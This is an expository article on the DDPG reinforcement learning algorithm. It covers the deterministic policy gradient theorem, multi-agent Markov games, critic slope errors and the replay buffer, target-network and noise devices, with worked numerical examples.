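# Deep deterministic policy gradient and its instabilities when several agents learn together

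## Learning continuous actions by trial and error

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for problems in which an action is a real number or a list of real numbers, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the angle of a steering wheel or the price of a good. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). With the same network design and training settings, the algorithm learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, legged locomotion and driving.

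Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) was designed in 2015 for a single learner. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) extended it to groups of agents that learn at the same time, because ordinary reinforcement learning methods, including DDPG, work poorly for such groups. Explaining why requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

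### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions lead to high rewards by trying many of them, without being shown the right one. At each time step it finds the environment in a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. If the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on s and a, the problem is a Markov decision process. Sometimes the agent sees only part of the state, called its observation. Lillicrap and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state, an assumption that is harder to keep when several agents each have their own observations.

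The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. At γ = 0.9, the same rewards add up to 10.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions, while a deterministic policy, usually written μ, gives one action μ(s) for each state s. The action value Q^μ(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following μ from then on. Because a need not be the action μ would choose, Q^μ is useful for comparing the policy's own action with the alternatives.

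Action values at neighbouring time steps have to agree with each other. The value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, given that the policy picks the next action. This is the Bellman equation, here for a deterministic policy:

Q^μ(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^μ(s′, μ(s′)) ]

E stands for the average over the rewards and next states that the environment may produce. The equation doubles as a learning rule. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives r = 1, and lands in a state where its current estimate of the next action value is 10. With γ = 0.99 the training target for the earlier estimate is

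1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

If the earlier estimate was 10.4, it is 0.5 below the target, and the learner moves it part of the way up. If the step ended the task, there is no next value, so the target is just the reward.

Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. It lets the agent learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. The last state gets the value 1 in the first episode, the middle state 0.9 in the second, and the first state 0.81 in the third. Errors also pass from later estimates to earlier ones. If the true next value in the example above were 8 rather than the estimated 10, the correct target would be 8.92, and nearly the whole error of 2 would pass into the earlier estimate.

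### Learning from another policy's data

An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover a better one, so it has to try other actions sometimes. The values it learns can then describe either the policy that gathered the data, including its exploration, or the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring.

When an agent values the two actions in its next state at 10 and 4 but explores by taking the second, SARSA and Q-learning compute different targets. SARSA, a classic on-policy method, uses the action the agent takes, so with r = 1 and γ = 0.99 its target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. It therefore learns the value of the exploring policy. Q-learning uses the best available action whatever the agent does, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. This makes it an off-policy method, which can learn about one policy from data gathered by another, such as an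 older or noisier version of the same policy. Murphy notes that the data can even be logs from a system that didn't use reinforcement learning.

DDPG is also off-policy. The Bellman equation above allows this because it averages only over the environment's response to an action. The action a comes from the recorded transition, and the learner computes μ(s′) from its current policy. A transition from a thousand episodes ago is therefore still good evidence about what follows from taking a in s, so DDPG keeps old transitions in a replay buffer and draws training batches from it. This assumes that the environment still responds to a in s as it did then.

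### The missing maximum

Q-learning has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* that it needs this maximum both to choose an action and to compute the training target. In a video game with a handful of buttons, finding the maximum is easy because a neural network outputs one value per button and the program picks the largest. When the action is a real number, the program can't compare every possible action, so finding each maximum means solving an optimisation problem over a function with no convenient shape. Lillicrap and colleagues judged this too slow to repeat at every time step with large networks.

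Dividing each dimension of a continuous action into a few settings, the obvious approach, makes the number of possible actions grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same point about state and action spaces together. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, like a human one. With only three settings per joint (full torque one way, none, full torque the other way), the arm has 3⁷ = 2187 possible actions. Nine settings per joint, still coarse for delicate work, give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. They also note that a naive grid throws away information, because the network treats settings 4 and 5 of a joint as no more related than settings 1 and 9.

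DDPG replaces the maximum with a second network, the actor, which represents the policy μ and maps a state directly to an action. The first network, the critic, estimates Q. The critic learns from bootstrapped targets as above, but with μ(s′) in place of the maximizing action. The actor learns by shifting its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Choosing an action takes a single pass through the actor, however many joints there are.

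An actor that climbs the critic's estimate stops at the nearest peak, even if another is higher. If the estimate has a peak of 5 at a torque of −0.8 and a peak of 8 at 0.7, with a valley between them, an actor that starts at −0.6 will probably stop at the lower one. Korkmaz and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of using an actor, along with extra settings to tune and the instability of training two networks that depend on each other.

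The 2015 argument against discretising has also weakened, because it applies only to a grid of joint actions. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) gives each action dimension its own small table of values and averages one value from each table to get the overall Q. The method can then maximise over each dimension separately, so the seven-joint arm needs 7 × 3 = 21 values instead of 2187. It performed about as well as leading actor-critic methods, including a direct descendant of DDPG, on tasks with up to 38 action dimensions.

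Because the critic averages separate values for each dimension, it cannot directly represent how dimensions interact. Suppose two motors earn a reward only when they push the same way. The two matching combinations must have the same total value as the two mismatched ones, so the critic cannot assign both matches higher values than both mismatches. Seyde and colleagues found that their method failed to coordinate reliably in a one-step game of this kind with heavy penalties for mismatches. It succeeded when the game ran over many steps and the motors could coordinate through the velocity they both observed.

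Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) continue this line of work in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, which starts with three settings per dimension and adds more during training. On eight simulated tasks with 2 to 12 action dimensions, their method had the best average result on four and came within 3.4% of the best on the others, but the comparison included no actor-critic method with continuous actions. Their tests suggest that adding settings where the estimated value is high contributed little, and that starting coarse mattered more. Korkmaz and colleagues use a critic that interpolates between a limited number of learned points so that its maximum always falls on one of them, which lets them find the highest-valued action without a grid or an actor. Their method matched TD3, the 2018 revision of DDPG, on standard tasks and did better where the permitted actions were restricted.

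### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to N agents. It consists of a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function. The next state depends on the current state and the actions of all the agents. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted return, choosing its actions based on its own observations. A Markov game with one agent that observes the full state is a Markov decision process.

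The reward functions determine whether a game is cooperative, competitive or mixed. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, as when two robots carry a table together. In a purely competitive game between two agents, one's gain is the other's loss, so the rewards sum to zero. All other games are mixed. In a typical mixed game, two sellers set prices. Both profit if prices stay high, but each profits from undercutting the other.

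With more than one agent, "the best policy" stops being well defined, because how well a policy does depends on the others. What remains well defined is the best response, the policy that earns an agent the highest expected return against given, fixed policies of everyone else. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each one is a best response to the rest. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected return, πᵢ its policy and π₋ᵢ the policies of the others, the condition is

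Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

At an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, but the outcome need not be good. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and three if both accuse the other. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other serves five years. Each suspect does better by accusing, serving no time instead of one year if the other stays silent, and three years instead of five if the other accuses. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to accuse, which leaves both worse off than if they had stayed silent. A game can also have several equilibria, in which case it is unclear which one a group of learners will reach.

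The equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is pure: each player picks one action with certainty. Some games have no pure equilibrium, and matching pennies is the simplest of them. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the pennies match, Even wins Odd's penny. If they differ, Odd wins Even's. The payoffs, with Even's first, are:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
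|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In every cell, the losing player would have won by turning the coin over, so no cell is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that both players randomise. Let p be the probability that Even plays heads and q the probability that Odd does. Even's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Odd's is the negative of that. If q is 0.6, Even gains 0.2 on average by playing heads and loses 0.2 by playing tails, so Even should always play heads, and Odd should then switch to tails. The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, where both players have an expected payoff of zero and neither can gain by changing strategy.

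This game is awkward for DDPG. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, so an actor that must output heads or tails cannot represent the equilibrium. It can if the action is instead the probability of heads, a number between 0 and 1, but learners that each follow their own gradient tend to circle the point (½, ½) without settling on it.

When several DDPG agents train together and perform poorly, the cause is not obvious. Some of the trouble may come from DDPG itself, which relies on bootstrapped targets, old data and an actor trained on an imperfect critic's estimates. Those problems would appear even if the agent were alone. Other trouble may come from the presence of other agents. As Lowe and colleagues observe, each agent's environment changes while the others learn, which undermines the assumption that made old data safe to reuse. One way to separate the two causes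 is to imagine freezing every policy except one. The agent still learning then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, finding a best response to the fixed policies, though perhaps with only a partial view of the state. Any failure that would disappear under this freeze depends on the other agents learning too.

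## The deterministic policy gradient

DDPG trains its actor by shifting the action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) proved that with an exact critic, this shift would follow the gradient of the policy's expected return. Researchers had previously believed that deterministic policies had no such gradient, or that computing it required a model of the environment. Hafner and Riedmiller had used a similar update with two neural networks in 2011, but without this proof. Lillicrap and colleagues built DDPG on the 2014 theorem.

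Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy μ, and J for its expected return from the start of the task. The deterministic policy gradient is

dJ/dθ = E[ dμ(s)/dθ × ∂Q^μ(s, a)/∂a ], with a = μ(s).

The first factor is the gradient of the action with respect to the policy parameters, and the second is the gradient of Q with respect to the action. The expectation E averages their product over the states the policy visits.

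Suppose the policy is a = θs with θ = 0.5, so the action in state s = 2 is 1. Suppose also that Q = −(a − 3)² in this state, which peaks at a = 3. The slope of Q in the action is −2(1 − 3) = 4, and the slope of the action in θ is s = 2, so the gradient in θ is their product, 8. A step of size 0.01 moves θ to 0.58 and the action to 1.16, and Q rises from −4 to about −3.39. The same step also changes the action in every other state (at s = 10, from 5 to 5.8), which is why the formula has to average over states. In DDPG, θ is the full set of weights in a neural network, and the chain rule gives the same kind of product.

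### From one action to the whole return

Changing θ also changes every later action, and so the states that the agent reaches. Surprisingly, the formula has no separate term for this effect. The proof in the supplement to *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* shows how the formula accounts for it.

Let V(s) = Q^μ(s, μ(s)) be the value of a state when the policy picks every action, including the first. By the Bellman equation, it is the immediate reward plus γ times the average of V(s′). A small change in θ affects this sum in three ways: through the reward for the current action, through the probabilities of the next states, and through the value V(s′) of each next state. The first two effects both come from changing the current action, and together they are the slope of Q in that action. This leaves

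dV(s)/dθ = dμ(s)/dθ × ∂Q^μ(s, a)/∂a + γ E[ dV(s′)/dθ ].

The last term has the same form one step later, so we can apply the equation again at s′, then at the next state, and so on. The result is a sum of slope products over all the states on the policy's path, where a state reached after t steps has weight γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the "average" in the theorem is an average only up to that constant factor.

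We can check the formula on a two-step task. The agent starts in state 1 and follows a = θs. Its first action becomes the next state, its second action becomes the reward, and the task ends. With θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the actions are 0.5 and 0.25. The return is γθ² = 0.225, and its derivative with respect to θ is 2γθ = 0.9. By the theorem, the first state contributes 1 × 0.45, because raising the first action by one unit raises the discounted reward by 0.45. The second state contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, so the total is also 0.9.

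The proof requires a bounded, closed set of states. The reward, the policy, the probability densities of the starting state and the next state, and the derivatives used in the proof must all be continuous. A reward that jumps when the action crosses a threshold violates these conditions, as does an environment in which each action leads to exactly one next state. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the formula still holds for the two-step task, which violates them. In longer deterministic tasks, however, the gradient can be infinite. If every step doubles a small deviation and γ = 0.9, the discounted effect of the deviation after t steps can grow like 1.8ᵗ.

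The derivation also holds the environment fixed while θ changes. In a Markov game, it therefore gives the gradient of one agent's return with the other agents' current policies held fixed.

### Comparison with stochastic policies

The older policy gradient theorem applies to stochastic policies. With π(a|s) for the probability density of action a in state s, the gradient is

dJ/dθ = E[ d log π(a|s)/dθ × Q^π(s, a) ],

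where E averages over actions as well as states. The update makes each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to its value. It never needs the slope of Q in the action, so it also works when actions are discrete.

Suppose the policy in the first example adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to its action of 1. If it samples 1.1, where Q is −3.61, the gradient estimate is −72.2. If it samples 0.9, where Q is −4.41, the estimate is +88.2. The two average to 8, the deterministic gradient, but each is about ten times as large in magnitude. With σ = 0.01, samples one standard deviation from the mean give estimates of about −792 and +808. Silver and colleagues cite the result that the variance of this estimate grows as 1/σ², so the gradient becomes harder to estimate as the policy's noise shrinks.

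The standard way to remove much of the noise in this example is to subtract the state's value, here about −4, from Q before multiplying. The two estimates at σ = 0.1 then become 7.8 and 8.2. Having many action dimensions is still a problem after this subtraction, because one sampled action tests Q in only one random direction. With small noise, an exact Q and the state's value subtracted, the expected squared error of one estimate of the action slope is m + 1 times the squared length of the true slope, where m is the number of dimensions. This factor is 2 for one dimension and 51 for fifty. The deterministic formula gives all fifty slopes at once without sampling actions.

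This saving depends on a good critic, which must learn the fifty slopes from noisy actions. An agent with a critic can also evaluate many sampled actions without trying them in the environment, so some of the extra samples a stochastic policy needs take only computation.

Silver and colleagues proved that the stochastic gradient converges to the deterministic one as the noise scale σ goes to zero, for noise distributions with bounded range that keep their shape as the chosen action moves. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, give a shorter derivation for Gaussian noise, which has unbounded range. The stochastic gradient then depends on the slope of a smoothed Q, which averages Q over nearby actions and approaches Q itself as σ shrinks. In both cases the expected gradient converges, but individual samples of it can become noisier as σ shrinks,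 as the example shows.

### The 2014 experiments

Silver and colleagues first compared the deterministic and stochastic gradients on a problem with no states, in which the cost is a quadratic function of an action with 10, 25 or 50 dimensions. Both learners fitted a linear critic to each batch of trials and then updated their policy once. The deterministic learner did better, and its advantage grew with the number of dimensions, reaching several orders of magnitude at 50. The deterministic learner explored with a fixed amount of noise, while the stochastic learner adjusted its own. The gap remained very wide when both used the same fixed noise, so the difference in exploration does not explain the result.

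On three standard control tasks with few action dimensions (mountain car, pendulum and a two-dimensional puddle world), the deterministic method was only slightly ahead of two stochastic ones over 30 runs. It also learned to make a simulated octopus arm with 20 action dimensions and 50 state dimensions hit a target. All ten runs reached a good solution, but the test included no stochastic method for comparison. The evidence for a large advantage therefore comes from the quadratic problem, where there are no later states and Q is very smooth.

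*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) derives a version of the theorem for continuous-time control, where stochastic policies have to sample new actions at very high frequency. Its DDPG variant learned faster and more stably than existing stochastic-policy methods across different time steps and noise levels.

### What changes with old data

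A deterministic policy does not explore on its own, so Silver and colleagues also gave an off-policy version of the gradient, which DDPG uses. A noisier behaviour policy gathers the data. The actor's update uses only the states from that data and computes the critic's slope at the action the current policy would choose in each state, so it needs no correction for the actions the behaviour policy took. Stochastic off-policy methods usually have to reweight each sample by how likely the current policy was to choose the recorded action.

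The states still come from the behaviour policy, so the off-policy version changes the objective to the current policy's value averaged over those states. It then keeps the first term of the derivative of V(s) and drops the second, which accounts for the effect of θ on later actions.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the two-step task took 0.8 as its first action, so the data contain the starting state 1 and the second state 0.8. If both states count equally, the exact derivative of their summed values is 1.7. The off-policy formula gives 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25. The missing 0.45 comes from the state 0.5, which the current policy would have reached but is not in the data.

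Silver and colleagues defended the omission by citing an argument that Degris, White and Sutton had made for stochastic policies in 2012. A later correction limited that argument to tabular policies, which store a separate choice for every state, as Graves, Imani and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021). They derived the exact off-policy gradient for both stochastic and deterministic policies. It has the same slope products but weights the states differently. Each state's weight is the behaviour policy's visits to it plus the discounted weight of the states from which the current policy leads to it. In the two-step example, this adds the state 0.5 with weight 0.9 and restores the missing 0.45.

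The error can change the policy the agent learns. Graves and colleagues built a task with three states, two of which look the same to the policy, where the usual off-policy methods converge to an inferior solution. They also showed that any weighting leads to the same stopping points if the policy is flexible enough to bring the gradient to zero in every state separately. Large networks that receive the full state may come close to this. Agents in a Markov game often can't, because different states may give them the same observation.

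### Accurate values, wrong slopes

The actor's update uses only the critic's slope at the action the actor currently chooses, so adding 100 to all of the critic's values leaves the update unchanged. A higher peak elsewhere or a large error at a distant action also has no effect, at least until the actor moves there.

Critics learn values, however, and a critic can have accurate values and a wrong slope. Suppose the true Q is again −(a − 3)² and the critic has learned

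−(a − 3)² − 0.01 sin(1000(a − 1)).

Its error is never more than 0.01 and is zero at a = 1. But its slope there is 4 − 10 = −6, so the same step of 0.01 moves the action from 1 to 0.76, away from the peak.

*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) generalized this point. It showed that the error in the policy gradient is at most L/(1 − γ) times the average error in the critic's gradient with respect to the action, where L limits how fast the action can change with the policy's parameters. The bound does not include the error in the critic's values. At γ = 0.99, the factor L/(1 − γ) is 100L.

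A neural network is unlikely to learn a ripple as fine as the one above, and Silver and colleagues expected a smooth critic with accurate values to have roughly correct slopes. But Saglam and Kalogerias (2024), in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that a function can match any finite set of values exactly and still have arbitrary slopes at those points. They consider it an open question whether the critics in DDPG and its successors learn accurate slopes. Na and Lee trained a DDPG critic on a task with a single state and a reward only for actions in a narrow band, and found irregular slopes across the range of actions. This task is a hard case because the true Q has jumps.

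### Compatible critics

The original remedy was to restrict the critic. Silver and colleagues call a critic compatible with a policy if replacing the true Q with it leaves the policy gradient unchanged. They proved that a critic is compatible if its slope with respect to the action, taken at the policy's own action, equals dμ(s)/dθ times a weight vector w, and if w minimises the mean squared error between that slope and that of the true Q.

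The critic's slopes in individual states can still be wrong. Suppose a policy a = θs visits the states 1 and 2 equally often, and the true action slopes there are 5 and 0. A compatible critic has slopes w and 2w, and the best least-squares fit is w = 1, which gives slopes of 1 and 2. The true gradient, summed over the two states, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5, and the critic's is also 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The errors cancel because least squares makes their sum zero when they are weighted by the coefficients of w, here 1 and 2, and the policy gradient weights the slopes by the same numbers.

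Such a critic can be the sum of a linear function of the action and any estimate of the state's value. It is then useful only near the current policy. For example, if Q = −(a − 3)² and the current action is 1, the tangent line at that action predicts a value of 4 at a = 3, where the true value is 0.

An ordinary deep critic meets neither condition. Its slope is a nonlinear function of its weights with no fixed relation to dμ(s)/dθ, and its training minimises errors in value rather than in slope. Silver and colleagues kept only the first condition in their experiments, fitting w by Q-learning because unbiased samples of the true slope are hard to get. DDPG does not meet the first condition either, because its critic is a deep network.

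Several later methods try to get better slopes without returning to linear critics. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presents a method that learns the slope explicitly alongside the value. D'Oro and Jaśkowski learned a model of the environment and used it to train the critic's slope directly. On simulated control tasks, their method learned at least as fast as the methods they compared it with over the first 100,000 steps. Training on slopes alone got stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept the usual value error in the loss.

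Saglam and Kalogerias estimate the slope from differences between the critic's values at nearby actions. In the ripple example, comparing a = 1 with a = 1.1 gives a slope between 3.8 and 4.0 instead of −6. Under their error bound, a wider gap between the actions reduces the error from the critic's values but increases the error from curvature in Q. Their method matched or beat leading alternatives on standard tasks.

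Na and Lee build the smoothing into the Bellman equation, and their results are less uniform. When they replaced smooth rewards with discrete levels, their version outperformed DDPG on six of seven tasks. With the ordinary rewards, DDPG scored higher on five of the seven, in one case by 4,276 to 189. This suggests that wrong slopes are not always the main obstacle, though it does not prove that DDPG's slopes were accurate on those tasks, because smoothing introduces its own bias.

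### Convergence

For years nobody had shown whether a deterministic actor-critic converges, or how fast. *Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gave the first guarantee for a finite number of updates, covering on-policy and off-policy learning and the Gaussian exploration noise common in practice. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) applies this analysis to a wider class of action spaces, assuming on-policy data and a linear critic. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead proves convergence for a method that avoids the deterministic gradient during training by learning a stochastic policy and switching off its noise at the end.

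DDPG's critic is a deep network, but *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier convergence analyses of actor-critic methods as largely confined to linear approximation. Na and Lee list the lack of convergence guarantees with deep networks among the limitations their own method inherits from DDPG.

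## The DDPG algorithm and the devices that stabilise it

Silver and colleagues had tested the deterministic policy gradient mostly with linear critics. When Lillicrap and colleagues replaced these with deep networks, training became unstable on hard problems. To stabilise it, they added four devices: a replay buffer, target networks, batch normalisation and exploration noise that changes slowly. The replay buffer and target networks came from the Deep Q Network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that had recently learned to play Atari games from the screen image.

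### One step of training

DDPG keeps four networks: the actor μ, the critic Q, and a target copy of each, μ′ and Q′. The copies start out identical to the originals. At every time step the program does the following:

1. Take the action a = μ(s) + noise, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer. If the buffer is full, discard the oldest transition.
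3. Draw a batch of N transitions from the buffer at random.
4. For each transition in the batch, compute the target y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)).
5. Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the mean squared error (1/N) Σ (y − Q(s, a))².
6. Adjust the actor's weights θ in the direction (1/N) Σ dμ(s)/dθ × ∂Q(s, a)/∂a, with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s).
7. Move every weight w′ of the target networks slightly towards its counterpart w: w′ ← τw + (1 − τ)w′.

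Steps 5 and 6 use different actions for the same state. If the buffer holds the action 0.4 for a state in which the actor would now choose 0.7, the critic trains at 0.4 but the actor follows the critic's slope at 0.7. The accuracy of that slope depends on how well the critic generalises from the actions it has seen.

In the original settings, each network had two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units, and about 130,000 parameters. The action entered the critic only at the second hidden layer. The learning rate was 10⁻⁴ for the actor and 10⁻³ for the critic. The discount factor was 0.99, the batch size 64, the replay buffer size 10⁶ and the target update rate τ 0.001. A squashing function at the actor's output kept actions within their limits, and small initial weights in the last layers kept the first actions and value estimates near zero.

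### The replay buffer

The usual optimisation methods assume independent samples, but consecutive transitions resemble each other. A simulated car on a long straight produces hundreds of nearly identical transitions, and a critic trained on them as they arrived would fit the straight and could lose what it had learned about bends. A random batch from a million stored transitions comes much closer to independence because it mixes straights and bends from many laps.

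The buffer also lets the agent reuse its experience. Once the buffer is full, each transition stays in it for a million steps, and at each step the agent samples 64 of the million stored transitions. The agent therefore samples each transition 64 times on average before discarding it.

The drawback of the replay buffer is that the agent trains on old data. The average transition in a full buffer is 500,000 steps old, so its state and action come from an earlier policy. The critic can still learn from it as long as the environment has not changed. New discoveries also take time to affect training, because the latest transition has only a 64 in a million chance of appearing in the next batch.

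Lillicrap and colleagues did not test DDPG without the buffer. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), Wang, Sudun and colleagues later varied the buffer size in DrQ-v2, a 2021 method that uses DDPG to learn from camera images. On one of three tasks, making a four-legged robot run, a small buffer led to poor performance. They think correlated samples were the likely cause.

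### The target networks

Without target networks, the critic's own estimate is part of its training target. Raising the estimate for one state and action usually raises the estimates for similar ones, often including the next state's, so the target rises as the estimate approaches it.

Suppose a critic with a single weight w gives one state-action pair the value w and the next pair the value 2w. There is no reward, so the correct weight is 0. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target for the first pair is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If w moves a tenth of the way there, it becomes 1.098, and the target rises to 2.17. A critic that trains only on this transition will increase w forever.

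With a target network at τ = 0.001, the target stays close to 1.98 and grows by only about 0.1% per update. This slows the runaway growth but doesn't stop it, so other transitions have time to correct it. For example, if the task ends after the second pair, that pair's target is 0, and training on it lowers w.

The lag is easy to compute. Each update closes a fraction τ of the gap between a target weight and the learned weight. If the learned weight changes once and then stays put, the target weight absorbs half of the change after n updates, where

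(1 − τ)ⁿ = ½, so n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − τ).

For τ = 0.001 this gives about 693 updates, and for τ = 0.005 about 138.

Bootstrapping makes the delay in the values much longer. Suppose an agent stays in one state and receives a reward of 1 at every step, so that the true value is 100 at γ = 0.99. Even if the critic matched its target perfectly after every update, the target network's error would shrink by only a fraction τ(1 − γ) each time. Starting from 0, the target network's estimate would take about 69,000 updates to reach 50 at τ = 0.001, and about 14,000 at τ = 0.005. Without a target network, the same critic would reach 50 in 69 updates.

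Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledged that target networks may slow learning, but found that the added stability far outweighed this. They needed target copies of both the actor and the critic to train the critic consistently without divergence. A slowly updated copy of the critic alone doesn't hold the target steady, because changes in the actor also change the action used to estimate the next state's value.

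Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, compared target update rates of τ = 1 (equivalent to no target network), 0.1 and 0.01 on a simulated hopping task. When they held the policy fixed, the critic's estimates converged to similar values at all three rates, although they fluctuated more at τ = 1. When the actor kept learning from the critic, fast target updates made the estimates diverge. On this task, the divergence required both bootstrapping and an actor that moved towards actions the critic overestimated, the problem TD3 addresses.

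### Batch normalisation

Observations come in different units. A joint angle might vary between −1 and 1 while a velocity varies between −50 and 50, and training settings that suit one may not suit the other. Batch normalisation, then a new technique, subtracts the batch mean from each input and divides by the batch's standard deviation. A batch of velocities of 10, 20 and 30 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Lillicrap and colleagues applied this to the state input, to all layers of the actor and to the critic's layers before the action enters. They could then use the same settings for many tasks without rescaling the inputs by hand.

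The drawback of batch normalisation is that a sample's normalised value depends on the rest of the batch. An agent choosing a single action has no batch, so its network uses running averages from training instead and computes a slightly different function.

Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem in critics that also normalise after the action enters the network. Suppose the actions in the buffer average 0 and the current actor's actions average 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the program normalises each batch by its own statistics, both averages become 0, and the critic receives the same input for a typical new action as for a typical old one. If it uses the buffer's running statistics instead, the old average stays at 0 and the new one becomes 2, so the inputs still differ.

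In a test on a pendulum task, where scores closer to zero are better, DDPG averaged −727 when the actor's update used batch statistics and −394 when it used running averages. The original DDPG avoided this problem because, in the critic, it normalised only the layers before the action input.

### Exploration noise

DDPG explores by adding noise to the actor's output. Because learning is off-policy, a designer can choose this noise separately from the learning rule. For physical tasks with momentum, Lillicrap and colleagues used an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which each noise value keeps part of the previous one. With their settings, and one unit of time per step, it is

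nₜ₊₁ = 0.85nₜ + 0.2εₜ,

where εₜ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Noise values one step apart have a correlation of 0.85, and those ten steps apart have a correlation of about 0.2. The agent therefore pushes in one direction for a while, and the pushes add up. Over 100 steps, their sum has a standard deviation of about 13. Independent noise with the same standard deviation at each step, about 0.38, gives a sum with a standard deviation of 3.8, because more of the pushes cancel.

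The exploration noise adds a setting that has to fit the time scale of the task. When Lillicrap and colleagues moved from the physics tasks to the driving simulator Torcs, they kept the network design and the other settings but had to change the noise.

### The 2015 experiments

Lillicrap and colleagues reported results for 26 simulated physics tasks and Torcs. They ran each task five times, for at most 2.5 million steps, and tested the policies without exploration noise. They scaled the physics scores so that random actions scored 0 and a planner scored 1. The planner had full access to the simulated physics but looked only 0.25 to 0.6 seconds ahead, so a learned policy could score above 1.

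The control was the older deterministic actor-critic with a replay buffer and batch normalisation, but without target networks. The table shows some results for agents that received joint angles, positions and similar measurements. The Torcs scores are raw rewards.

| Task | DDPG, average | DDPG, best | Control, average | Control, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 0.903 | 1.206 | −0.008 | 0.425 |
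| Pendulum | 0.946 | 1.021 | 0.099 | 0.951 |
| Hopper | 0.676 | 0.936 | 0.078 | 0.917 |
| Single-joint reaching | 0.981 | 1.102 | 1.010 | 1.083 |
| Torcs | −393 | 1,840 | −911 | 1,962 |

DDPG had a higher average score than the control, which had no target networks, on every task except single-joint reaching. The control did worse than random actions on average in seven of the 26 physics tasks, but its best score was above 0.9 in 13 of the 26. Learning without target networks was therefore often possible but unreliable.

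DDPG was not reliable on every task either. On Torcs, some runs learned to complete a lap and others failed to learn a sensible policy, which explains the gap between the average score of −393 and the best score of 1,840. If that best score is one of the five in the average, the other four runs averaged about −950. With only five runs per task, one unusually good or bad run can change the average considerably.

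The same algorithm could learn from camera images, using convolutional layers and batches of 16. With images, the average score on the cheetah task fell from 0.903 to 0.457, but on some simpler tasks the agent learned just as fast.

In their ablation, Lillicrap and colleagues compared learning curves on a selection of tasks with target networks alone, batch normalisation alone and both together. Learning without target networks was very poor in many tasks, and only the combination did well on every task tested. They varied neither the replay buffer nor the type of noise, so their experiments do not show how much either contributed.

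### Which devices lasted

Replay buffers and target networks remain standard in DDPG, though common settings have changed. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, now has a target network that moves five times as fast as the original:

| Setting | Lillicrap and colleagues | Fujimoto and colleagues | Stable-Baselines3 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
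| Critic learning rate | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| τ | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 64 | 100 | 256 |
| Exploration noise | Correlated | Independent Gaussian | None unless the user adds it |

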